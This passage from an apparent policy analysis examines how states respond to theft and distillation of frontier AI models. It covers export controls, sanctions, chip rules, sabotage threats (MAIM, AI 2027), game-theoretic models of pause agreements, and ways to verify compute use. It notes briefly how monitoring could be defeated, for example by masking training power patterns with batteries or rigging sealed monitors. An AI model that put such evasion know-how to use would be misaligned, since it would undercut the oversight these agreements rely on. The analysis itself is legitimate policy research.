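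The September advisory recommends a more aggressive defence, in which a company sends suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, or varies its answers to make them less useful for training. This risks harming honest customers. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. The honest customers then get worse answers without knowing why. Distillers may notice sooner, since NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers already test answers for signs of such countermeasures.

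### State control of laboratories

A government can also take control of who uses a model, or of the laboratory. It can then impose security the company would not have paid for and bring in staff from the intelligence agencies. These measures do not affect any copy the rival already has.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order is the clearest recent example of export controls on a model, though it had nothing to do with copying. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American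 use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government was concerned about misuse. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

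The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deal with the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

A government that discovered a theft could use the same power within hours, but it would mostly affect people other than the thief, because a state that holds the weights can run the model without an account. The order would stop distillation while it lasted, as the June order presumably did by accident. It would also do damage at home. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that venture capitalists and technology leaders warned that the freeze would give foreign rivals a chance to catch up. That fear was probably exaggerated for a freeze of under three weeks, since Anthropic could keep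 developing other models, although its foreign employees lost access to its two best ones.

### Prosecutions and sanctions

Prosecutors can punish a thief within their reach, as they did Linwei Ding. They can rarely arrest hackers who work for a foreign government from its territory, so a victim state is more likely to sanction the companies that benefit. Sanctions can make it harder to sell products built on the stolen model and may make the next theft unprofitable, but they don't remove the copy.

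The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April, would give the government 180 days to determine which companies had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts they used. The government would publish the names, and a committee led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which bars companies from buying American technology without a licence. The president could also freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but both houses of Congress still had to pass it.

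The article in Just Security defends letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions. If sanctions were automatic, a Chinese company would gain nothing by stopping the theft, whereas a president who can withhold them has something to bargain with. But this works only if the company believes the president will impose them, and the article concedes that the United States has a disappointing record on Chinese theft of intellectual property.

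In July several officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. Kratsios added that legitimate distillation is vital to open AI development. Axios wrote that these statements could provide a basis for acting against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

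Two days after Kratsios's warning, more than 200 AI and technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models and asking for narrow legal remedies instead of broad restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested treating distillation as a breach of contract and leaving it to the courts. A few weeks later, Sobolik complained in *America's NIMBY Problem with China* that the administration had still not responded to the copying. He blamed American companies that want a tough China policy as long as it does not reduce their own profits. He wanted penalties large enough to outweigh what the Chinese companies gained, tighter chip controls, and perhaps a ban on Chinese open models.

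Sobolik was right that warnings imposed no penalty on the Chinese companies. Anthropic reported far more distillation between May and July, after the memorandum, than it had in February. The company may have become better at detecting the campaigns, but there is no sign that the memorandum deterred anyone. Sobolik's remedies also have drawbacks. Sanctions would disrupt American businesses that have built products on Chinese models, and a ban could not erase the copies people have already downloaded.

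### The September advisory as diplomacy

The three agencies wrote the advisory as technical advice for American companies, but publishing it was also a diplomatic act. It appeared on 8 September, a couple of weeks before Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet in Washington. The agencies alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns, since a stronger charge would have been harder to prove and to set aside at the summit.

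American officials expressed different levels of alarm. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, said that the campaigns threatened to close the gap, according to Help Net Security. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that on the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Both could be right, since a country that copies its rival's models can come very close to the rival without overtaking it.

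China denied the accusation the next day. Its commerce ministry said American security agencies were using state power to serve the interests of individual companies, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, but it also offered constructive talks. The threat applied to future sanctions, not the advisory. Bessent's threat in July was also conditional, so either government could still back down without embarrassment, and the summit went ahead.

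### Chip restrictions

After a theft, chip controls can still limit how many copies the thief runs and how soon it trains a successor, though an intelligence service may want only a few copies.

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on overseas data centres. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Assuming 16 chips per copy, as before, that is enough to run 46 copies of a trillion-weight model, but far too little to train a frontier model. The rule also covers chips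 that are already installed if their owner starts using them to serve such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The department's stated aim was to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" abroad, and it did not present the rule as an answer to copying. Even so, the rule reduces what Chinese companies can gain from distillation, because they need chips to train on the answers they have collected. It matters less for stolen weights, which an intelligence service would probably keep on computers in its own country. The rule is badly aimed as a punishment for copying, since it applies equally to Chinese companies that never distilled an American model and would give no relief to a company that stopped.

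The November rule also rescinded a Biden administration regulation that the government had never enforced. This removed a control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The change makes little difference to theft, because thieves take weights without seeking an export licence.

The rule may not last. According to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The paper also notes that the Commerce Department had previously said its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, so the legal authority for the change is open to question.

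China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and again threatened countermeasures. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump also suggested that week that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of press reports.

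### Faster development

A leader can also respond by speeding up its own development. Suppose a theft cuts its lead from seven months to three, and the thief builds on the stolen model at the leader's old speed. If the leader speeds up by 20 percent, it needs 20 months to regain its seven-month lead. If the thief has fewer chips and advances at 60 percent of the leader's old speed, the leader recovers in 10 months without speeding up, or in just under 7 if it does.

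Speeding up gains a state little time against a thief that is short of chips, and it uses resources and makes the state less careful. It also fails if the thief can copy the next model too. But a frightened government may speed up without weighing these drawbacks. After the Soviet atomic test, the United States hurried to build the hydrogen bomb even though it still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

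### Sabotage

A state whose model has been stolen may try to stop the thief from using it. It can attack the thief's chips, power supply or software, but it cannot count on destroying the model file, because the thief can keep copies offline. In the earlier example, sabotage that delayed the thief by three months would remove most of the benefit of the theft.

Delays of this kind can be short. In 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran replaced them within months. But a few months matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme, because the stolen model loses value while the thief makes repairs.

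In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States responds to a theft with sabotage. Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company, in February 2027. They waited until then because they expected the company to notice the theft and prevent a second one. An AI monitoring the company's network detects an unusual transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory that has the copy. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main AI data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan while the Chinese engineers get the copy running.

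This story cannot show that governments would act this way, but it helps check whether the steps fit together. The victim is lucky to detect the theft at once and to be certain that a state was responsible. Its retaliation fails for a plausible reason, because a state that has just stolen from its rival will expect an attack and prepare for it.

### Threatening sabotage in advance

Sabotage might work better as a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state holds back from trying to dominate the world with AI because it expects its rivals to disable the project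 first. The rivals could start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on its power and cooling, and finally bomb its data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other which actions they would respond to and how, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

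The threat of sabotage discourages states from racing in the same way as the threat of theft, by lowering what they can expect to gain. But sabotage risks a war and doesn't give the saboteur a model, so a threat to sabotage is less believable than a threat to steal.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike a project that has not attacked anyone. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see enough of each other's progress to know when to strike, or that sabotage would do lasting damage. There is also no clear point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas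 a nuclear launch is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that a government unsure of its rival's progress may strike much too early or wait until the project has succeeded.

Once another state has stolen a model's weights, destroying the laboratory that built the model no longer eliminates it. A follower that has stolen the leader's best model also has more reason to sabotage the leader, since it could damage the leader's data centres and be ahead until the leader recovered. The leader may therefore be in most danger just after a theft it has not noticed.

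### Military force in simulated races

No state has gone to war over an AI model, so the nearest thing to evidence comes from simulation games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two political actions and which AI research to fund, and can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

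Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. At least 39 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

Across all the games, theft of model weights or training secrets was among the most common events, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give a count. When a team did its research in secret, winning often depended on whether it could hack its rivals or keep them out. Companies usually sided with their own governments. As the race neared its end, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Some teams negotiated at the last minute, but the agreements were often hasty, and some parties broke them.

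The games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the outcomes and reported the results from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules gave every team a score for cyber power, which encourages hacking, and players could order an attack in the last ten minutes without causing real casualties. Teams usually turned to force because they faced losing, and sometimes because they feared that the winner's AI was unsafe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not describe force as a typical response to theft.

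### When a rival cannot steal

Katzke and Futerman claim in *The Manhattan Trap* that security strong enough to keep spies out could provoke an attack. A rival can wait as long as it expects to steal the winning model. If security rules that out and the rival expects to lose for good, it may try to destroy the project.

In this invented example, better security against theft leads a state to attack instead. Suppose the state would lose 10 units by falling behind for good. If it attacks, it loses 6 units to retaliation and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so its average loss is 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8. If it attempts a theft, it loses 1 unit and succeeds with probability *t*, so its average loss is 1 + 10(1 − *t*). It prefers theft as long as *t* is above 0.3. If better security cuts the chance of a successful theft from 50 to 20 percent, the average loss from attempting theft rises from 6 to 9,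 and the state attacks.

If retaliation would inflict a loss of 9 units instead of 6, the state would lose 11 on average by attacking, more than the 10 it would lose by doing nothing. It would then keep trying to steal, even with a 20 percent chance of success. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would probably suffer very heavy losses if it openly attacked the other. Katzke and Futerman's warning applies mainly to a government that thinks falling behind would be about as bad as a major war. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage might well think so.

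Covert sabotage is cheaper than a missile strike and easier to deny, so a state that has failed to steal a rival's model would probably try it first. But a laboratory with no outside connections and carefully vetted staff is hard to sabotage from a distance for the same reasons it is hard to steal from. That leaves physical attacks on its buildings or power supply, which carry a much greater risk of war.

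Conflict can also break out when security is weak. In *AI 2027*, the victim attacks because of the theft. In the games, theft was common, but losing teams still often used force. A full assessment would have to compare the attacks that theft prevents with those it provokes, and nobody has good numbers for either.

Strong security can also frighten a rival by hiding how advanced an AI project is. Chinese leaders who knew nothing about a closed American laboratory might believe it was weeks from superintelligence when it was years away. The United States could reduce that danger by letting China learn what a model can do and how many chips it runs on, without handing over the weights.

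## Whether theft makes restraint easier or harder to agree on

Two rival states will agree to limit their AI development only if each expects to do better under the limits than in an open race. The agreement will then hold only if each expects to do better by keeping its word than by racing ahead in secret. Theft affects both comparisons, and it can strengthen the case for signing while weakening the case for complying, or the reverse.

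### The argument from equality

A state that expects spies to erase its lead gives up little by accepting limits. States that are nearly level also find equal limits easier to accept, since neither has to surrender an advantage.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) made this case in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race, because each has a good chance of losing. They doubted that China had caught up with the United States, but argued that if it had, both countries should race less.

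They also argue that each step ahead may be worth more than the last. For example, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might bring a country 5 percent more of the world's output, while AI that is 10 percent better might bring 20 percent more. Two evenly matched states would then each gain little from their first steps ahead, which the other could match anyway.

But a small advantage can matter most when rivals are level. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness of 5, adding 0.1 to a state's score raises its chance of winning from 50 to 62 percent if the two are level. If the state is already 0.5 ahead, the same gain raises its chance only from 92 to 95 percent. A small advantage also matters in the footrace, because the winner takes everything however narrow the victory. The runners can safely cancel the race only because each can see whether the other has started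 running, and a secret AI project is much harder to see.

Equality that depends on theft may also be temporary. A leader that expects to fix its security within a year might prefer to rebuild its lead before negotiating.

### Why a thief may not want a deal

A follower that can steal the leader's models has less need to bargain for them, so the leader has less to offer in return for limits. Goldstein and Salib suggest a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful models at the same time. A follower that already copies the leader's best models gets much of this benefit without sharing control or admitting inspectors.

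The leader could ask the follower to stop spying as part of the deal. But the follower would be trading a reliable way to stay close behind for a promise, and it might reasonably wonder what would happen if the leader broke that promise.

### One theft with two effects

In this invented example, an agreement is worth 5 to each state, winning a race is worth 10, and losing is worth nothing. If both states race, the expense and danger reduce each state's payoff by 4. If one races in secret while the other keeps its word, they reduce the secret racer's payoff by 2.

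Before any theft, the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning an open race. Its average payoff from racing is 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, so it refuses the agreement. If a theft cuts its chance to 60 percent, that payoff falls to 2, and the leader accepts. The follower wants the agreement in both cases, since its average payoff from an open race is −3.5 before the theft and 0 afterwards.

Each state then decides whether to keep its word. Without stolen weights, a follower that secretly races has a 30 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoff from cheating is 3 − 2 = 1, so it complies. With stolen weights, its chance rises to 80 percent and its expected payoff to 6, so it cheats. The leader's expected payoff from cheating falls from 7.5 with a secure lead to 4 with an insecure one. The two states cannot trust each other in either case, because the leader would cheat before the theft and the follower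 would cheat after it.

Signing and complying are separate decisions. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would sign, because the agreement is worth more to it than an open race, which is worth 4. It would then cheat, because cheating is worth 6. Both states keep the agreement only if neither has more than a 70 percent chance of winning by cheating. The example may understate the leader's temptation, because it gives the leader the same chance of winning whether the follower is racing or paused. If a paused follower were easier to beat, even the leader with the insecure lead might cheat.

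*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that can enforce rules about their own use, suggests that the most stable agreement is the one that least increases the chance of winning for the first state to break it. In the example, cheating raises the follower's chance from 5 to 30 percent without stolen weights and from 40 to 80 percent with them, increases of 25 and 40 points.

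### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. It helps to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both of them worse off.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to a costly war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The stronger state can expect 70 from a war and the weaker one 10, so any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than war. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be unable to convince each other that they will keep to the settlement.

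Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced the second reason to shifts in power. A weak state can promise its stronger rival a generous share of whatever they are disputing. Once it becomes strong, it may want to break that promise, and it will if its power grows far and fast enough. The rival foresees this and uses its strength while it still has it.

A follower that may soon steal the leader's weights is in the position of Powell's rising state. In the example, its promise is sincere while its chance of winning by cheating is 30 percent, but it will break the promise once that chance reaches 80 percent. A leader that foresees this may refuse to sign even though nobody has stolen anything yet. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning an open race, which is worth 3 to it, while an agreement that both sides keep is worth 5. If the leader signs and the follower then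 steals the weights and cheats, the leader gets at most 2. It should therefore sign only if it puts the chance of that happening below two in three. If it would get nothing, the limit falls to 40 percent.

A state with a temporary advantage could use it by continuing to race or by attacking. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

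Payments can sometimes solve the problem. Before the theft, the follower in the example could offer trade concessions worth 3 to the leader for as long as the leader complied. The leader would then get 8 by complying and 7.5 by cheating. The follower would be left with 2, which is more than the 1 it would get by cheating or the −3.5 in an open race.

After the theft, no payment gives both states a clear reason to comply. The leader would have to pay the follower more than 1 to stop it from cheating, which would leave the leader with less than the 4 it could get by cheating. The theft added 50 percentage points to the follower's chance of winning by cheating and took only 35 from the leader's. If states can pay each other to comply, theft makes an agreement easier only when it reduces the leader's temptation to cheat by more than it increases the follower's.

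A rising state can also limit its own future power. Chadefaux (2011) points out in *Bargaining over power* that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to reassure their rivals. This is harder with stolen weights, because a thief cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. The thief could instead accept limits on the chips it would need to run the model widely or train a successor.

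A false suspicion can cause the same trouble as a real theft. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes how the political scientists Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 Iraq War: the American government attacked to prevent a shift in power because it believed that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme, which did not exist. A follower that has not stolen a model would have similar trouble proving its innocence, and the leader might refuse to make a deal with it.

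### Scarce chips and shared danger

The result of the example changes if the thief has few chips or if racing is more dangerous:

| Situation (complying pays each state 5) | Leader in an open race | Leader cheats | Follower cheats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1 | Leader refuses |
| Theft, thief has enough chips | 2 | 4 | 6 | Follower cheats |
| Theft, thief is somewhat short of chips | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4 | Agreement holds |
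| Theft, thief is very short of chips | 4 | 6 | 3 | Leader cheats |
| No theft, racing costs twice as much | 1.5 | 5.5 | −1 | Leader cheats |
| Theft, racing costs twice as much | −2 | 2 | 4 | Agreement holds |

A shortage of chips makes a thief more likely to comply, because it gets less out of the stolen model, but the shortage also makes the leader more confident of winning. In the third row, the leader has a 65 percent chance of winning and a cheating follower has 60 percent, so both comply. In the fourth, the chances are 80 and 50 percent, and the leader cheats. China had far fewer chips than the United States in 2026, so the fourth row may describe the two countries better than the second. In that case, the bigger obstacle to an agreement after a theft would be whether China could trust the United States.

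If both governments see racing as more dangerous, and so count it as twice as harmful, theft helps restraint in this example. Without a theft, the leader signs an agreement but then cheats, because it is still very likely to win the race. After a theft, neither state has enough to gain from cheating.

The model by Roussel and colleagues shows a similar effect. In it, a state will join a mutual pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough:

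*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be, and *q* is the state's chance of losing if both states pause. *W* is the winner's advantage, *s* is the chance that a winner who races avoids catastrophe, and *B* is how much a state improves its odds by racing while the other pauses. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), *s* is 0.85 and *B* is 1.5, this simplifies to roughly *C* ≥ 5.2*q* − 1.

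When two states are equal, each has a 50 percent chance of losing the race, and a pause between them can hold if both think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. For a follower with an 88 percent chance of losing, that ratio must be at least 3.6, because it has more to gain from racing while the leader pauses. A theft that made the states equal would therefore let them pause even if they feared a catastrophe less.

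However, equal states depend more on trust. On the same assumptions, each would race if it expected the other to race, unless it thought a catastrophe would be almost nine times as bad as winning would be good. A leader with only a 12 percent chance of losing would pause whatever the follower did if *C* were above about 1.4. If *C* is above 3.6, both unequal states would pause without needing to trust each other, while equal states might pause or race.

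A very large shared danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a state complies partly because it expects its rival to restart development if it cheats. But if a race would probably end in catastrophe, the rival may prefer to stay paused. In a scenario where racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the threat to restart is not credible for the first six months of a pause, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible. With Gan's standard monitoring cost, the agreement is workable only between about month 6 and month 10.

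### Trust after a discovered theft

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a promise alone could be enough when a state's survival is at stake. But they argue that checks on compliance do not have to be perfect, because each state needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back.

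The final payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for their own trust dilemma show how confident a state might need to be that its rival will hold back. Each state gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *q* can expect 5*q* from holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back if *q* is at least one third.

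Suppose a leader is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back. If it discovers a theft and its confidence falls to 30 percent, it will race. The theft can also make racing more attractive to the thief. If stolen weights raise the thief's payoff from racing alone to 4.5, the thief will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the leader will too. Theft can therefore reduce trust while raising the amount of trust that restraint requires.

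It is less clear how much trust a discovered theft should destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms agreements while spying on each other. Stealing a model also does not break a promise to stop training new ones unless the agreement bans spying too. A leader might reasonably treat a theft before the talks as normal espionage, but a theft during the agreement would be harder to excuse, because the thief would be gaining on a rival that had agreed to stop training.

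Even so, however honest the thief is, the leader has reason to worry, because a rival with the weights has a better chance of winning if it cheats on an agreement. This is true even if the rival stole them before anyone proposed one. A verified limit on the rival's chips might reduce that chance.

### Before and during a pause

If both states know about an earlier theft, they can account for it when they negotiate. The leader may ask for stricter limits on chips, and the follower can ask for equal treatment because it is no longer far behind. If the theft is still secret, the leader may sign an agreement believing that it is seven months ahead and has plenty of time to respond to cheating. It would probably have asked for different terms if it had known that the follower was only three months behind.

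Theft during a pause is more dangerous because the stolen model does not become outdated. In the earlier example, the thief was three months behind after spending two months getting its copy running. If the leader has paused, the thief is only one month behind after those two months. If the thief then secretly builds on the copy at 60 percent of the leader's old speed, it passes the leader less than two months later. Overtaking the leader takes about 3.7 months in total, compared with 11.7 months of secret work without the theft.

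Existing arms agreements mostly limit physical things, such as missiles, that inspectors can count. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, no existing treaty regime can deal with the first-strike incentive that easily copied model weights create.

In Gan's agreement game, the lost months matter because a rival with less time to respond needs more intensive monitoring to have the same chance of discovering cheating in time. Each state's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if its rival discovers the cheating in time and the race restarts. Cheating has no advantage over complying if the chance of discovery in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32 percent. With Gan's standard monitoring cost, the agreement is worth having only if the rival has at least 6.9 months to respond.

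In Gan's main example, the leader starts with 12 months to respond to a cheating follower. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project started later would move faster. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, and after two years the leader would have only 5.7 months to respond. Gan's model tests Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project to pause development for five years.

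If a theft left the leader only 3.7 months to respond, Gan's agreement would be unworkable from the start. If monitoring cost half as much, the leader would need just under 3.5 months, so the agreement could hold at first, but only barely. These figures depend on invented payoffs and costs, but they show how a theft could shorten a pause that looked safe when the states signed it.

Equal states may be more willing to sign an agreement, but they have less time to stop a state that cheats. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the states also have equally good models, a state that cheats is ahead immediately, and whether an agreement can work depends on how long a lead the cheater needs. No agreement is workable at the standard monitoring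 cost if a six-month lead is decisive, but an agreement can last for about a year if it takes a 12-month lead.

Greater equality does make an agreement last longer in Gan's game. An agreement preserves each state's existing share of power, so a weak follower gains less from it and has more reason to cheat. The agreement lasts under three months if the leader can expect 60 percent of the control over AI in an open race, but almost 19 months if the states can expect equal shares. An earlier theft that strengthened the follower's position could therefore prolong an agreement, but only if the leader still had enough time to respond to cheating.

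Overtaking a paused leader may also achieve little. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader's frozen model. But the follower advances slowly once it has nothing left to copy, and the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, after the planned 36-month pause. Cheating makes sense for such a follower only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's defences.

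The leader could reduce the danger by securing its weights before or early in a pause. Strict security is less of a burden during a pause, because a leader that has stopped developing new models does not fall behind when security slows its researchers. But a leader with secure weights is also more tempted to cheat. The follower would need a way to check that the leader was not using its closed buildings and isolated networks to hide a training run.

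## Checking an agreement between states that spy on each other

If the United States and China agreed to stop training new models, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Inspectors could look for hidden training runs, but an inspector who sees enough to rule one out may also learn how the laboratory builds its models. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control of every kind, because inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that they endanger it.

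One case is Iraq, where United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq complained that some of the inspectors were American spies. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed targets that included units protecting Saddam Hussein. The next month, American officials admitted that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to spy on Iraq. Iraq kept the inspectors out until late 2002. It had destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier, but it could not prove this without the inspections it feared.

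In an invented example, an agreement is worth 3 units more to each state than an open race, and a 40 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If the inspected state loses half a unit in leaked secrets for every 10 percentage points of that chance, it loses 2 units to inspections that deter cheating, and the agreement is still worth having. If it loses a full unit for every 10 points, no level of inspection works, because any that deters cheating would leak at least 4 units' worth of secrets, more than the state gains from the agreement.

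### What an inspector could learn

Agreements on AI are hard to check because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that agreements are hardest to reach when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can recognise a missile silo from outside without searching every factory, but with AI they would have to look at computers that banks, hospitals and the army may share.

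An inspector in a data centre can count the chips and see how they are connected. Someone who knows how long a training run lasts and how many chips it uses can roughly estimate how large the next model will be. But to find out exactly what the chips are computing, somebody has to examine the code, the data or the weights, which are what a spy would want to steal.

A machine could examine a state's AI systems in place of human inspectors and report only whether they comply with the agreement. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and international experts developed such a device for nuclear warheads. It measured the plutonium inside a closed container and showed a green or red light, without revealing the warhead's design. No treaty has used it. Such a device is useful only if the host is sure that it contains no hidden transmitter and the inspector is sure that the host has not rigged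 the light.

Limiting how much data a monitoring device can send out would protect a model's weights much better than it would protect training secrets. Suppose a sealed monitor can send out only 1,000 bytes a day. A spy who controlled it would need almost 3 million years to leak a one-terabyte model. But in one year the spy could get 365,000 bytes, enough for about 60,000 words of notes on how the laboratory trains its models.

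### Ways to check computing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks on computing that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and his colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

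| Method | What it can show | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and roughly how much power they use | Little that is secret | In use |
| Power and heat sensors | Whether chips are busy, and sometimes whether they are training | Size and timing of training runs | Sensors exist, but not a system that resists cheating |
| Network taps | How much data chips exchange | The data itself, if the tap is badly designed | Ordinary taps exist, but not ones both states would trust |
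| Reports from the chips | Which programs ran | Program details, if the protection fails | Basic versions are on sale, but their owners can defeat them |
| Repeating part of the work | Whether a declared training run was genuine | Code, data and weights, unless a sealed computer does it | Research stage |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Anything the staff know | Possible now, if staff dare to speak |

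Power use is the easiest thing to measure. A hundred thousand H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts. Meta reported in 2024 that when tens of thousands of chips train one model, they can pause and restart together, which makes a data centre's power use rise and fall by tens of megawatts. Chips that serve customers do not pause and restart together. But a state could hide the pattern with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless calculations, and companies already smooth their power use to protect the grid.

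Network taps rely on another difference between training and serving customers. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while a group of 16 chips answering questions can work mostly alone. Limiting the traffic between groups would therefore hinder training but have little effect on customers. The distinction is less clear for newer methods, in which a model spends much of its training writing answers that a program then grades. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that some training could work with one exchange of disks a day, which a tap might miss.

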